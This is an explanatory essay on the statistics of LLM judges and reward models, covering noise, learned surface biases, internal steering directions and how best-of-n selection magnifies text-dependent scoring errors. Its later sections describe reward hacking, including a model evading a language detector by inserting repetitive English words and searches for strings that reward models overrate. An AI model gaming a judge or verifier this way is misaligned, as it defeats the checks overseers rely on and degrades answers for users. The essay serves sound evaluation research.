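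A simpler check is to count how many scores fell. A ceiling can hide a rise but can't turn it into a fall, so symmetric noise should lower no more than about half of the scores. In the essay experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, LLaMA took marks off at least 19 of the 20 informal essays. If each essay had an even chance of losing marks, this would happen in only about one in 50,000 such experiments. Symmetric noise near a ceiling therefore can't explain the losses, whatever the clean marks were.

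### A curved scale

Noise can also shift the average on a scale without a hard limit, if the score follows a curve as the reading changes. Let $g(x)$ be the score for a reading $x$, and let the noise $\varepsilon$ have a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. When the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$g(x+\varepsilon) \approx g(x) + g'(x)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}g''(x)\,\varepsilon^2$$

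Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ averages zero, and the average of $\varepsilon^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so

$$\text{average score} \approx g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 g''(x)$$

The average shifts by half the noise variance times the curve's second derivative, which measures how the curve bends. Where the curve bends downward, a step up in the input raises the output less than an equal step down lowers it, so the average output falls.

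*Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019) uses the same formula to study how changes in body temperature affect animals. In one example, an animal that spends half its time at 21°C and half at 31°C has a lower average metabolic rate than one that stays at 26°C. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a curved function generally differs from its value at the average input.

The Bradley–Terry curve, which converts the gap between two reward model scores into a probability, bends in this way. A gap of 2 means an 88.1% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. If noise changes the gap to 1 or 3 with equal probability, the chance becomes 73.1% or 95.3%, which averages 84.2%. The second derivative at a gap of 2 is about −0.080 and the noise variance is 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 4.0 percentage points, close to the actual fall of 3.9.

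The formula fails when the noise is large. If the gap moves by 4 in either direction, the formula predicts an average of 24%, but the true average is 56%. Denny recommends averaging the function over many random values instead, which works however large the variation is.

While the noise is small, doubling its standard deviation should roughly quadruple the shift. The shift should also change sign where the curve starts bending the other way. On the Bradley–Terry curve this happens at a gap of zero, so noise moves the average probability towards 50% from either side. Researchers can check for this effect by looking at the scores before converting them to probabilities. If typos leave the average gap at 2 but lower the average probability, the drop comes from the curve.

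According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that LLM graders bunch their scores towards the middle of the scale. Noise on a bounded or curved scale would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to avoid extreme marks. Repeated scoring could help distinguish these explanations, because a grader with that tendency could give the same middling mark every time.

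### Why rare verdicts become more common

Many judges turn a reading into a verdict by comparing it with a cut-off. Suppose the readings of a large set of posts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge flags posts more than 2 above the average, which is 2.3% of them. Typos then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, which widens the spread to 1.25, because the variances add ($1 + 0.75^2 = 1.25^2$). The average reading stays the same, but the judge now flags 5.5% of the posts.

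Grellety and Golden (2016), in *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy*, explain how symmetric noise can shift a result in one direction, using surveys that count children as malnourished if a measurement falls below a cut-off. In a normal distribution, 13.6% of children are between one and two standard deviations below the average, and only 2.1% are between two and three. If errors carry the same fraction of each group across the boundary between them, more than six children move below it for each one that moves above it. In the paper's simulations, modest errors could more than double the reported rate of malnutrition. A larger survey doesn't help, because the imbalance doesn't depend on the number of children.

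The direction of the shift depends on which side of the cut-off most of the population is on. *Influence of non-directional errors in anthropometric measurements and age estimation* (Grange, Mock and Collins, 2024) simulated surveys of stunting (being very short for one's age). Noise raised the measured stunting rate from 16% to 24% when the average child was one standard deviation above the cut-off, and lowered it from 84% to 76% when the average child was one standard deviation below. When the average was exactly on the cut-off, noise caused no net change.

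Astronomers call this Eddington bias, after Arthur Eddington, who described it in 1913. *Objects in Kepler's Mirror May be Larger Than They Appear* (2012) estimates that errors in measuring planets' sizes inflated the count of planets larger than 3.4 Earth radii by 17%. *Unveiling the Milky Way* (2015) attributes the bias to the second and higher derivatives of the distribution. This is the same curvature argument, applied to the number of items at each value instead of to the score.

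When the number of items at value $x$ falls as $e^{-kx}$, the noise has the same effect on the counts as adding $\tfrac{1}{2}k\sigma^2$ to every value. *Statistics Meet Systematics* (2025) describes the bias as such a shift. So you can't tell from the number of flagged posts whether a judge has become noisier or has started to overrate every post slightly.

If a judge misreads verdicts at random, its false positive and false negative rates both equal some probability $d$. With a true share of abusive posts of $P$, the earlier formula for the share that the judge flags then reduces to

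$$P + d - 2dP$$

If a judge has a 5% chance of mislabeling any post, and 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive, then on average it wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless posts and misses 5 of the abusive ones. It therefore reports 14% of the posts as abusive instead of 10%. False flags outnumber misses nine to one because there are nine times as many harmless posts as abusive ones.

The same formula appears in psychology. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and many psychologists attributed these errors to flawed rules of thumb. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, showed that random errors in recalling past events would produce the same pattern. To test this, they asked people to estimate the probabilities of event A, event B, both events, and at least one of them. By the rules of probability, the sum of the first two minus the sum of the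 last two should equal zero, and the effects of the noise cancel out in this calculation. The result averaged close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased.

The usual check for judges starts with equal numbers of each verdict. With 500 abusive posts and 500 harmless ones, a 5% error rate produces 25 errors each way. But equal pools are not enough if one kind of verdict is closer to the cut-off. Suppose the harmless posts' readings are one noise standard deviation below the cut-off and the abusive posts' readings are three above it. Symmetric noise would flip about 79 of the harmless posts and about one of the abusive ones. Researchers therefore also need to know how close each clean verdict was to changing, which they can estimate, for example, from the probability that an LLM grader assigns to each label.

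### Choosing items by their scores

An edit can seem to lower scores when it has no effect. Suppose 900 answers all deserve a 7, but by chance a judge gives 300 of them a 6, 300 a 7 and 300 an 8. To test whether typos harm good answers, a researcher selects the 300 that scored 8, adds typos and has the judge score them again. Their average falls to about 7, but it would have fallen just as much without the typos.

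The loss is smaller when answers really do differ in quality. If the scores are normally distributed with an average of $m$, and repeated scores have a correlation of $r$, an answer that first scored $s$ will on average score

$$m + r(s - m)$$

the second time. With an average of 6 and a correlation of 0.8, answers that first scored 9 will average 8.4, while those that first scored 3 will average 3.6. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s after comparing the heights of parents and their children. The winner of a best-of-n selection has usually had some luck as well, so its score tends to fall if the judge marks it again.

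The best check is to score an unselected set of answers. If a study requires high-scoring answers, researchers can select them with one run and use a second run of the clean text as the baseline. They can also rescore the selected answers without an edit and subtract any change in score. *Unveiling the Milky Way* uses another method. It selects galaxies by their estimated mass and rate of star formation, then adds the same measurement errors again several times to see how far each round moves the result.

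Regression to the mean can also look like a ceiling effect. An answer whose clean score is high by chance looks close to the ceiling and then falls when the judge scores it again, so a graph of score changes against clean scores will slope downward even without a ceiling. This is unlikely to be a serious problem in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, who requested 400 clean scores of each answer from each grader, so chance has little effect on the averages.

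### Which measured shifts could be noise?

Noise can't explain some of the largest shifts. If a grader compares two equally good answers and makes random mistakes, each answer should win about equally often. The strong preference for markdown in Soumik's experiment must therefore have another cause. Random misreading also moves an acceptance rate towards 50%, but Llama-3.1-8B accepted 86% of answers after seeing mostly "yes" examples, compared with the human standard of 56.5%.

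It is harder to tell whether noise explains the bias-labelling experiment, where typos flipped 240 of Llama's verdicts to "biased" and only 2 to "neutral". Ryu and colleagues argue that if noise had merely degraded the judge's signal, flips would have increased equally in both directions. This follows only if neutral and biased verdicts were equally close to changing.

Typos flipped 11.4% of Llama's neutral verdicts and 0.1% of its biased ones. Symmetric, normally distributed noise would produce the same rates if every neutral verdict were 1.2 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary and every biased verdict were 3.0. Neutral also lies between two biased verdicts, one for each person, so a large enough change in the reading in either direction could make a neutral verdict biased.

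Heavier typos provide a rough test of this explanation. At full intensity, they turned 403 neutral verdicts into biased ones, which would require noise about 1.4 times as strong as at the lower intensity. Noise that strong should also have turned about two dozen biased verdicts neutral, but only eight changed. This counts slightly against the explanation, but the prediction is based on just two flips at the lower intensity. With so few, any number from about seven to 48 would be plausible.

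Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing responses with an even mix of labels may have favoured unusually ambiguous ones. If so, many of the neutral verdicts could have been close to the boundary. The researchers recorded only the label each judge gave, not its probability, so their data don't show how close the verdicts were.

Repeating the experiment and recording the judge's probabilities would help settle the question. For each response, researchers could compare the log-odds of "biased" against "neutral" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) before and after adding typos. If the log-odds became more spread out but their average stayed the same, symmetric noise would be a plausible explanation for the lopsided flips. If the average moved towards "biased", the typos would be shifting the judge's assessments in that direction.

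## What judges have learned to reward and punish

If typos change the average of a judge's internal estimates as well as their spread, the cause must lie in the judge. It may have learned to treat polish as a sign of quality, or to favour text it can easily predict. Some of its verdicts may require the whole text, while others can be reached from a fragment. It may also give a default answer when the text is unfamiliar. Several of these explanations could apply to the same verdict.

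### Surface clues in preference data

A reward model learns which of two responses people chose, but not why. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts showing that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. Suppose the figure is 60%, and a reward model can detect only which response is longer. It predicts the choices best by scoring the longer response 0.41 points higher, because under the Bradley–Terry model that gap means a 60% chance of being preferred.

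Reward models give length some of the credit for information because length is easier to measure. If people chose long answers only because they contained more information, a model that measured information perfectly would not need a bonus for length. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call traits like length "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many human criteria into one score.

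A modest bonus for structure can decide most close comparisons. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset behind many open reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points. The researchers then used a language model to write structured and unstructured versions of the same answers, and the judges they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The judges could have reached that rate without exaggerating the pattern in the data, because a bonus of 0.64 would win 90% of the comparisons if the other differences between two versions had a standard deviation of half a point.

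People also liked most of the lists. Three people compared the two versions of 100 answers for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, but on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, which understates the problem because the two correlations have opposite signs.

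The size of an imbalance in the data is a poor guide to how strongly a judge leans. In the Skywork sample, when only one response contained jargon, people chose it just 54.4% of the time. If only a few hundred pairs differed in this way, the gap from 50% could be partly chance.

Written guidance doesn't necessarily keep such a bias out of the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model with a visible coefficient for each item in a rubric. The preferences came from the language model Gemma, which was told to follow the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but the coefficient for sycophancy was positive.

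Some of these learned clues are useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study in which balancing the lengths of responses in the training data weakened the link between length and reward. The balancing also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response. A judge that ignored length completely would lose some information about quality.

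### Does changing the data change the lean?

Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested this by training a reward model twice on the same Skywork pairs, with different weights the second time. They measured the lean with RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right response.

| Task and training | Right response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
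|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original weights | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat, new weights | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Code, original weights | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Code, new weights | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |

With the original weights, the model usually preferred a wrong chat response if it was the more elaborate one. The new weights removed this preference in chat without reducing accuracy on responses in the same style, but they changed nothing in code.

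The chat result shows that the training data can control the lean, but it doesn't prove that the original imbalance created it, because training against a lean might cancel it whatever its source. The researchers chose the weights to improve results on RM-Bench itself. About 5% of the weights were negative, which swapped the "better" and "worse" labels in those pairs.

As a side effect, the new weights made the model much worse at judging responses to harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, where a full answer is better than a refusal. When the full answer was also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points. The researchers suspected the cause was 2,112 training pairs, less than 3% of the total, in which people had preferred an answer at least twice as long as a refusal. The new weights had sharply reduced the influence of these pairs. When the researchers restored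 the pairs' normal weight and retrained the model, the drop shrank to 13.3 points. So this small group of pairs had taught the model much of its preference for answers over refusals.

Reward models seem to learn to rely on surface clues during training. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) removed surface features such as formatting from the preferred responses, measured how much the reward gap changed, and gave less weight to the pairs with the largest changes. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench items where the wrong response was more elaborate. When they measured the changes only before training, accuracy was 38.5%, slightly below an ordinary model's 41.3%. When they kept measuring throughout training, it rose to 50.0%. This evidence is indirect, and their measure sums the absolute changes in the gap, so it doesn't show whether a given feature raised or lowered the reward.

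These experiments are about length, layout and tone. A penalty for typos could arise in the same way if people tended to reject misspelled responses, but language models write many of the responses in preference datasets and rarely misspell words. The training pairs may therefore contain too few typos for a reward model to learn much about them. It could still learn to favour the usual style of those responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families, and linked this to the families whose text dominates the open preference datasets.

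### Text that is easy to predict

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising a whole text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Now suppose a typo breaks one word into two fragments, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The perplexity rises to about 3.6, although a person would hardly slow down. If judges prefer text with low perplexity, typos should lower their scores.

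Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed this preference to explain why some models favour their own writing. They compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of chatbot answers with human choices, using a dataset of 33,000 conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's.

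The study couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, but it could for six open models. Five of the six clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. The comparison with people matters because easily predicted text may also be better, in which case people should favour it too. But the models are old, and because the study didn't edit any answers to change their perplexity, something else that differs between the answers could explain the result.

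Two later studies suggest that perplexity explains only part of these preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in different languages. The difference in log perplexity had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

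*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference in the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, where it should disappear if familiarity fully explains it. Self-preference remained substantial on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no self-preference), but very little remained on HealthBench, where the ratio was 1.03.

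Fluency could explain the lower marks for informal and non-native essays, but not why the same changes of style hardly affected programming marks. It also doesn't directly explain why a judge would label a misspelled response biased, since that label isn't a higher or lower rating. Comparing common misspellings, such as "recieve", with rarer ones that are just as easy to read could help isolate the effect of fluency. A judge that responds to perplexity should penalise the rare ones more, while a judge that treats any misspelling as carelessness should penalise both about equally.

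### Verdicts that can rest on a fragment

Ryu and colleagues have a different explanation for the flips from "neutral" to "biased". In their account, a judge has to take in the whole response to conclude that it favours neither person, but a name and an incriminating phrase may be enough to conclude that it points to someone. Typos make the response harder to interpret as a whole, so the judge bases its verdict on the parts it can still read.

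In one example, a response mentions only one of the two people, and the judge correctly labels the clean version neutral. When typos are added, the judge labels the response as pointing to the person it mentions. This could happen if the typos leave the name recognisable but obscure the words around it.

The imbalance could be large. Suppose a response contains four relevant cues, each with a 90% chance of surviving the typos. All four survive only 66% of the time, but at least one survives more than 99.9% of the time. If a neutral verdict requires all four cues and a biased verdict requires only one, typos will cause many flips to "biased" and almost none to "neutral". The same reasoning implies the opposite direction for other tasks. A judge that accepts an answer only if every step is correct will reject it if a single step looks wrong, so typos should cause rejections.

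Ryu and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it directly. They note that the imbalance was smaller in the more robust judges, but almost any explanation based on the typos would predict that. The interpretation also doesn't obviously explain why Llama switched from the first person to the second much more often than the reverse, since both verdicts are biased and either could be based on a fragment.

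Putting typos in chosen words would test whether the judge relies on the fragments that survive. Typos in a phrase such as "we don't have any information" should push verdicts towards "biased", while typos in the name should have much less effect or push them towards "neutral". If typos in both places have the same effect, the judge is probably not relying on surviving fragments.

### Falling back on a default

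A network may also give much the same answer to any unfamiliar input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed this across eight datasets, including sets of corrupted images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often moved towards a constant, usually one close to the best single guess possible without the input.

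The best guess depends on how training penalises errors. If a model predicts marks and the penalty is the squared error, the best guess is the average mark. If it gives probabilities for two labels, and 70% of the training examples have the first label, the best guess is 70% for that label.

In a judge that gives marks, this would pull unfamiliar answers towards some middling mark, so good answers would lose marks and bad ones would gain them, even far from the ends of the scale. A ceiling effect, by contrast, matters only near the top. In a judge that gives verdicts, typos would push verdicts towards the default label. This could explain why Llama shifted towards the second person, whom it already favoured on clean text. But Llama's most common verdict on clean text was "neutral", so the default can't simply be the label it uses most.

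Kang and colleagues did not study LLM judges, and misspelled English is much more familiar to a language model than a badly corrupted photograph is to an image classifier, because the web text that language models learn from is full of typos. A default verdict should still be easy to look for. Researchers could give a judge scrambled responses with no readable content, record its verdicts, and see whether lighter typos push verdicts in the same direction.

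### Notes that lower the score

Xu and colleagues looked for the source of judges' biases inside the models. They started with 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and, for each of seven kinds of cue, made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. Seven judges, instructed to be strict, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Average clean score | Change with favourable cues | Change with unfavourable cues |
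|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.71 | +0.24 | −0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.53 | +0.18 | −0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.61 | +0.15 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.48 | +0.10 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.39 | +0.08 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.42 | +0.07 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.27 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, while favourable ones had little effect. The column for favourable cues leaves out two of the seven kinds, reviewers' approval and the author's identity, both of which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores even in their favourable versions. Including them would have increased the contrast between the two columns.

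The individual cues differ a great deal. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on all 4,500 answers:

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Most found it helpful | −0.46 | Most found it unhelpful | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Positively perceived group | −0.19 | "Known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Citations | Plausible reference added | +0.02 | "Citation needed" added | −0.79 |
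| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.78 | Not reviewed by any human | −0.57 |
| Source | "GPT-4" | +0.01 | "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Tone | More scholarly | +0.17 | More emotional | −0.07 |

Xu and colleagues compare the contrast to negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad news more weight than good. But the favourable and unfavourable versions of a cue are not equally strong. A note that "claims above are not supported by any cited source" is a direct criticism, while an added reference is easy to overlook. "Known extremist" is also much stronger than its favourable counterpart, "LGBTQ+ advocate". The judges could therefore be equally sensitive in both directions and still react more to the unfavourable versions.

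For two of the cues, part of the penalty may have come from the presence of a note, whatever it said. A note about reviewers lowered Llama's scores by about one point on average across its two versions, and its content moved them by about half a point either way. By the same calculation, a note about the author lowered the scores by about 0.6 points, and its content moved them by about 0.4 either way. The presence of a note about revision had almost no effect. This split is only a rough guide because it assumes that the two versions of each note are equally strong.

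Most of these edits add a statement about the answer, so they differ greatly from typos. The change of tone is probably the most comparable to typos because it altered the wording. One emotional version calls the moss in a forest "wretched" and "damp", yet such rewrites lowered the average score by only 0.07 points. If the rewrites also raised perplexity, which the researchers didn't measure, the small drop would be evidence against the fluency explanation for this judge.

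A judge that can't check an answer itself might have good reason to trust a note about reviewers. To find out whether people would react the same way, Xu and colleagues asked graduate students to compare 250 edited answers with their originals for each of six kinds of cue. The average ratings were all within 0.06 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But the students saw both versions together and could tell the answer was the same, whereas the judge saw one version at a time.

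### Directions inside the judge

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the model gave its score, once for the clean answer and once for the edited one. Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction that describes how the cue changed the hidden state.

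These directions had a lot in common. For each of the five cues analysed this way, five underlying directions accounted for at least 83% of the variation between answers. Different cues moved the model's internal state in different directions, and these differences were clearer in later layers.

A hidden state could change without affecting the score, so the researchers also changed it themselves. For a hidden state $h$, a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, they calculated

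$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and let the remaining layers run as usual. If $v$ affects the score, adding it while the judge reads a clean answer should lower the score as the cue did, and subtracting it while the judge reads an edited answer should bring the score back up.

The next table shows how far scores moved when the researchers added a direction to clean answers. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

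| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Not reviewed | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A random direction of the same strength had only about a tenth to a sixth of the effect, so the shifts did not come from simply disturbing the model. That test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction among 4,096 dimensions will hardly overlap with whatever determines the score. In a harder test, swapping in another cue's direction had a bit less than half the effect of using the cue's own direction. This suggests that the cues lower the score partly through a shared mechanism but also have separate effects.

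Steering also worked in reverse. For the three cues in this test, subtracting the direction removed 52% to 62% of the difference between the edited and clean scores. It removed 45% to 54% when the researchers estimated the direction from one group of answers and applied it to another.

The test shows that these directions can move scores, but not that cues normally lower scores through them. Adding a direction moved scores about twice as far as the cue did, because the researchers had searched for the strength with the largest effect that still kept the answers in roughly the right order. They acknowledge that the judge may also use other mechanisms. They also estimated the directions only from answers whose scores had changed by at least two points, and tested the reverse steering on answers selected in the same way. The findings therefore apply to large shifts in susceptible answers, and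 the judge may treat a typical answer differently.

The directions also helped with prediction beyond those answers, as the basis of the simple predictor described earlier. Its 82% success rate on three unseen benchmarks is an AUC of 0.82, and the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 with other choices of the three benchmarks. A more complex predictor did better on the familiar benchmarks (0.90 against 0.87) but worse on the unseen ones (0.75), probably because it had learned details specific to the familiar questions.

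Detecting whether an answer contained an unfavourable cue was much easier, with an AUC of 0.97. The judge's internal state nearly always reflected the cue, even when the score stayed the same. The text-only predictor that did worse on the harder task was a prompted language model with no training for the task. A text classifier trained on the same examples might have done much better, especially since several cues use fixed phrases, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the information is available only inside the judge.

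## Why selection favours errors that depend on the text

Once a judge has learned to reward a feature such as markdown, the damage depends on what people do with the scores. If 5% of answers have the feature and each gains three points, the average over all answers rises by only 0.15. But if a system generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the same three points can decide nearly every choice. The argument that selection magnifies such errors has four steps:

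1. Selection keeps the answers with the highest scores, whether the points come from quality or from the judge's mistakes.
2. If the judge overrates a trait, every answer with that trait gets extra points.
3. The system that writes the answers can produce the trait.
4. The trait therefore becomes more common among the selected answers, and their scores rise by more than their quality does.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument is sound, but it does not account for how much quality selection loses, and it does not apply to some directional errors.

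### Picking the best of 100

Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge that picks the best of 100 answers gets an average quality of 2.51. Adding candidates raises this average only slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ on the expected best of $n$ such answers, so even with a million candidates the average is at most 5.3.

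Now add random noise $Z$ to the quality $Q$, so that the judge's score is $S = Q + Z$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + (s - \mathbb{E}[Q] - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula requires quality to be normally distributed and the noise to be independent of quality. It is exact if the noise is also normal, and approximate if the noise never strays far from its average. With a noise variance of 0.4275, each extra point of score raises expected quality by 1/1.4275, or 0.70, points. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.00 and an average quality of 2.10. Its score is therefore 0.90 points too high on average, but a higher score still means higher expected quality because the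 fraction in the formula is always positive.

Another judge has no random noise but adds 3 points to any answer with a harmless trait, such as a closing line saying that the author carefully revised the answer. The trait appears in 5% of answers, regardless of quality. This judge's errors have the same variance as the noise ($3^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.4275$), but its winner has an average quality of only 1.23, and 95% of its winners have the trait. About five answers in each hundred have the closing line, and the judge usually picks the best of those five. The best of five random answers has an expected quality of 1.16.

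The trait could also make answers worse. Suppose it lowers quality by 2 points and the judge overrates it by 5, so the net advantage is still 3. The judge picks the same answers as before, but their average quality is now −0.68. A random pick would average −0.10, so choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers is worse than not using the judge.

| Judge | Random pairs ranked correctly | Quality of best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
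|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Independent normal noise | 82% | 1.29 | 2.10 | 2.71 |
| Overrates a harmless trait | 95% | 1.09 | 1.23 | 2.25 |
| Overrates a harmful trait | 91% | 0.35 | −0.68 | 0.25 |

The usual accuracy test is a poor way to rank these judges. Of the four, the noisy judge gets the most pairs wrong, yet it makes the best selections of the imperfect judges at every size. The two judges that overrate a trait look accurate because, in about 90% of random pairs, either both answers have the trait or neither does.

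With the harmful trait, too, selecting from more candidates doesn't always lower quality. Quality peaks at about five candidates and falls below chance by 100. It is above chance again at 1,000, because around 50 candidates then have the trait and the best of them is good enough to make up for the two points the trait takes off.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain curves like this with an exact formula. Let $u$ be an answer's rank by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is

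$$V_n = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

An answer at rank $u$ beats each rival with probability $u$, so it beats all $n-1$ rivals with probability $u^{n-1}$. When $n$ is 100, half of the winners come from the top 0.7% of scores, so a judge can score 99% of answers accurately and still select badly.

Gui and colleagues also prove that $V_n$ can fall as $n$ grows only if $q(u)$ falls somewhere, that is, if answers with higher scores are worse on average over some range. In the example with the harmful trait, $q(u)$ falls around a score of 2.5, where answers with the trait start to outnumber those without it.

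### Luck and traits

The calculation for the harmless trait doesn't depend on why those answers got 3 extra points. If a fault in the judge gave the bonus to a random 5% of answers, the top-scoring answer out of 100 would have the same average quality, 1.23. In a single round of best-of-n, rare large errors lower the quality of the selected answer whether or not they depend on the text.

The difference appears when the judge scores the winner again. The winner's first score averages about 4.1 in both cases. If the bonus was luck, the second score averages about 1.4, because the answer has only a 5% chance of getting the bonus again. If the bonus came from the closing line, the second score is still 4.1. Rescoring the winners therefore exposes bonuses that came from luck but repeats those that came from a trait of the text.

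The system that writes the answers can also learn to add a closing line, but it can't learn to get a random bonus. If it imitates the winners, the trait could go from 5% of its answers to 95% in one round, while a random bonus would still go to 5%. This is the main reason to worry more about errors that depend on the text, and it means the generator's abilities matter as much as the judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive "exploitable" only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it.

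If the trait is harmless, the judge ranks answers correctly again once they all have the closing line, because each gets the same 3 extra points. The scores are still 3 points too high, and users have to read a pointless sentence. But a harmful trait lowers the quality of every answer by 2 points for as long as the generator keeps using it.

### Leans that do little damage

A uniform offset has no effect on best-of-n, and neither does any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, because Gui and colleagues' formula uses only that order. The offset can even differ between questions, as long as it is the same for all answers to one question, because best-of-n compares only those answers. But if a company pooled answers to different questions and kept the top tenth, a judge that scored one topic too high would cause that topic to be overrepresented among the answers kept.

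Common traits do less damage than rare ones. If half of the 100 answers had the harmless closing line, the judge would still pick the best of about 50, and the winner's average quality would be 2.25. If only one answer in a hundred had the line, the judge would have almost no choice whenever it appeared.

A penalty for a rare trait lowers the quality of the chosen answer even less, because it leaves most of the candidates unaffected. If the judge took 3 points off 5% of 100 answers, it would pick the best of the other 95, with an average quality of 2.49 instead of 2.51. The effect is small because the trait is rare, not because the judge subtracts points. Taking 3 points off every answer without the closing line produces the same ranking as adding 3 points to every answer with it.

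That average also doesn't show that answers with the penalised trait would almost never win, however good they were. This matters a great deal if the trait is a pupil's dialect and the judge is awarding a scholarship, though it hardly matters if the trait is an odd layout that a chatbot uses now and then.

A generator can often avoid a penalty by changing how it writes, though the results may be strange. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. The model Qwen learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese and then improved, but later than usual. Another model, OLMo, evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Neither behaviour would suit a user who wanted an explanation in ordinary English.

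A model can't avoid penalties that depend on the question, because it can't make its assigned problems easier. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, best-of-n can't find one.

### Traits that the generator can't produce

Best-of-n can return only what the underlying model writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit this way depends on how often the model produces it and how many answers the system draws. If an exploit appears with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent answers contains it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With 100 answers, this probability is 99.4% for an exploit in 5% of answers and 0.01% for an exploit in one answer per million.

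Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for exploits of this rare kind by using a search algorithm to find strings that the reward model Starling 7B would score highly. The best string scored about 1.9 points above the average for text from the chatbot Llama 2. But the probability that Llama 2 would write it was about one in $10^{582}$, so no feasible number of draws would produce it.

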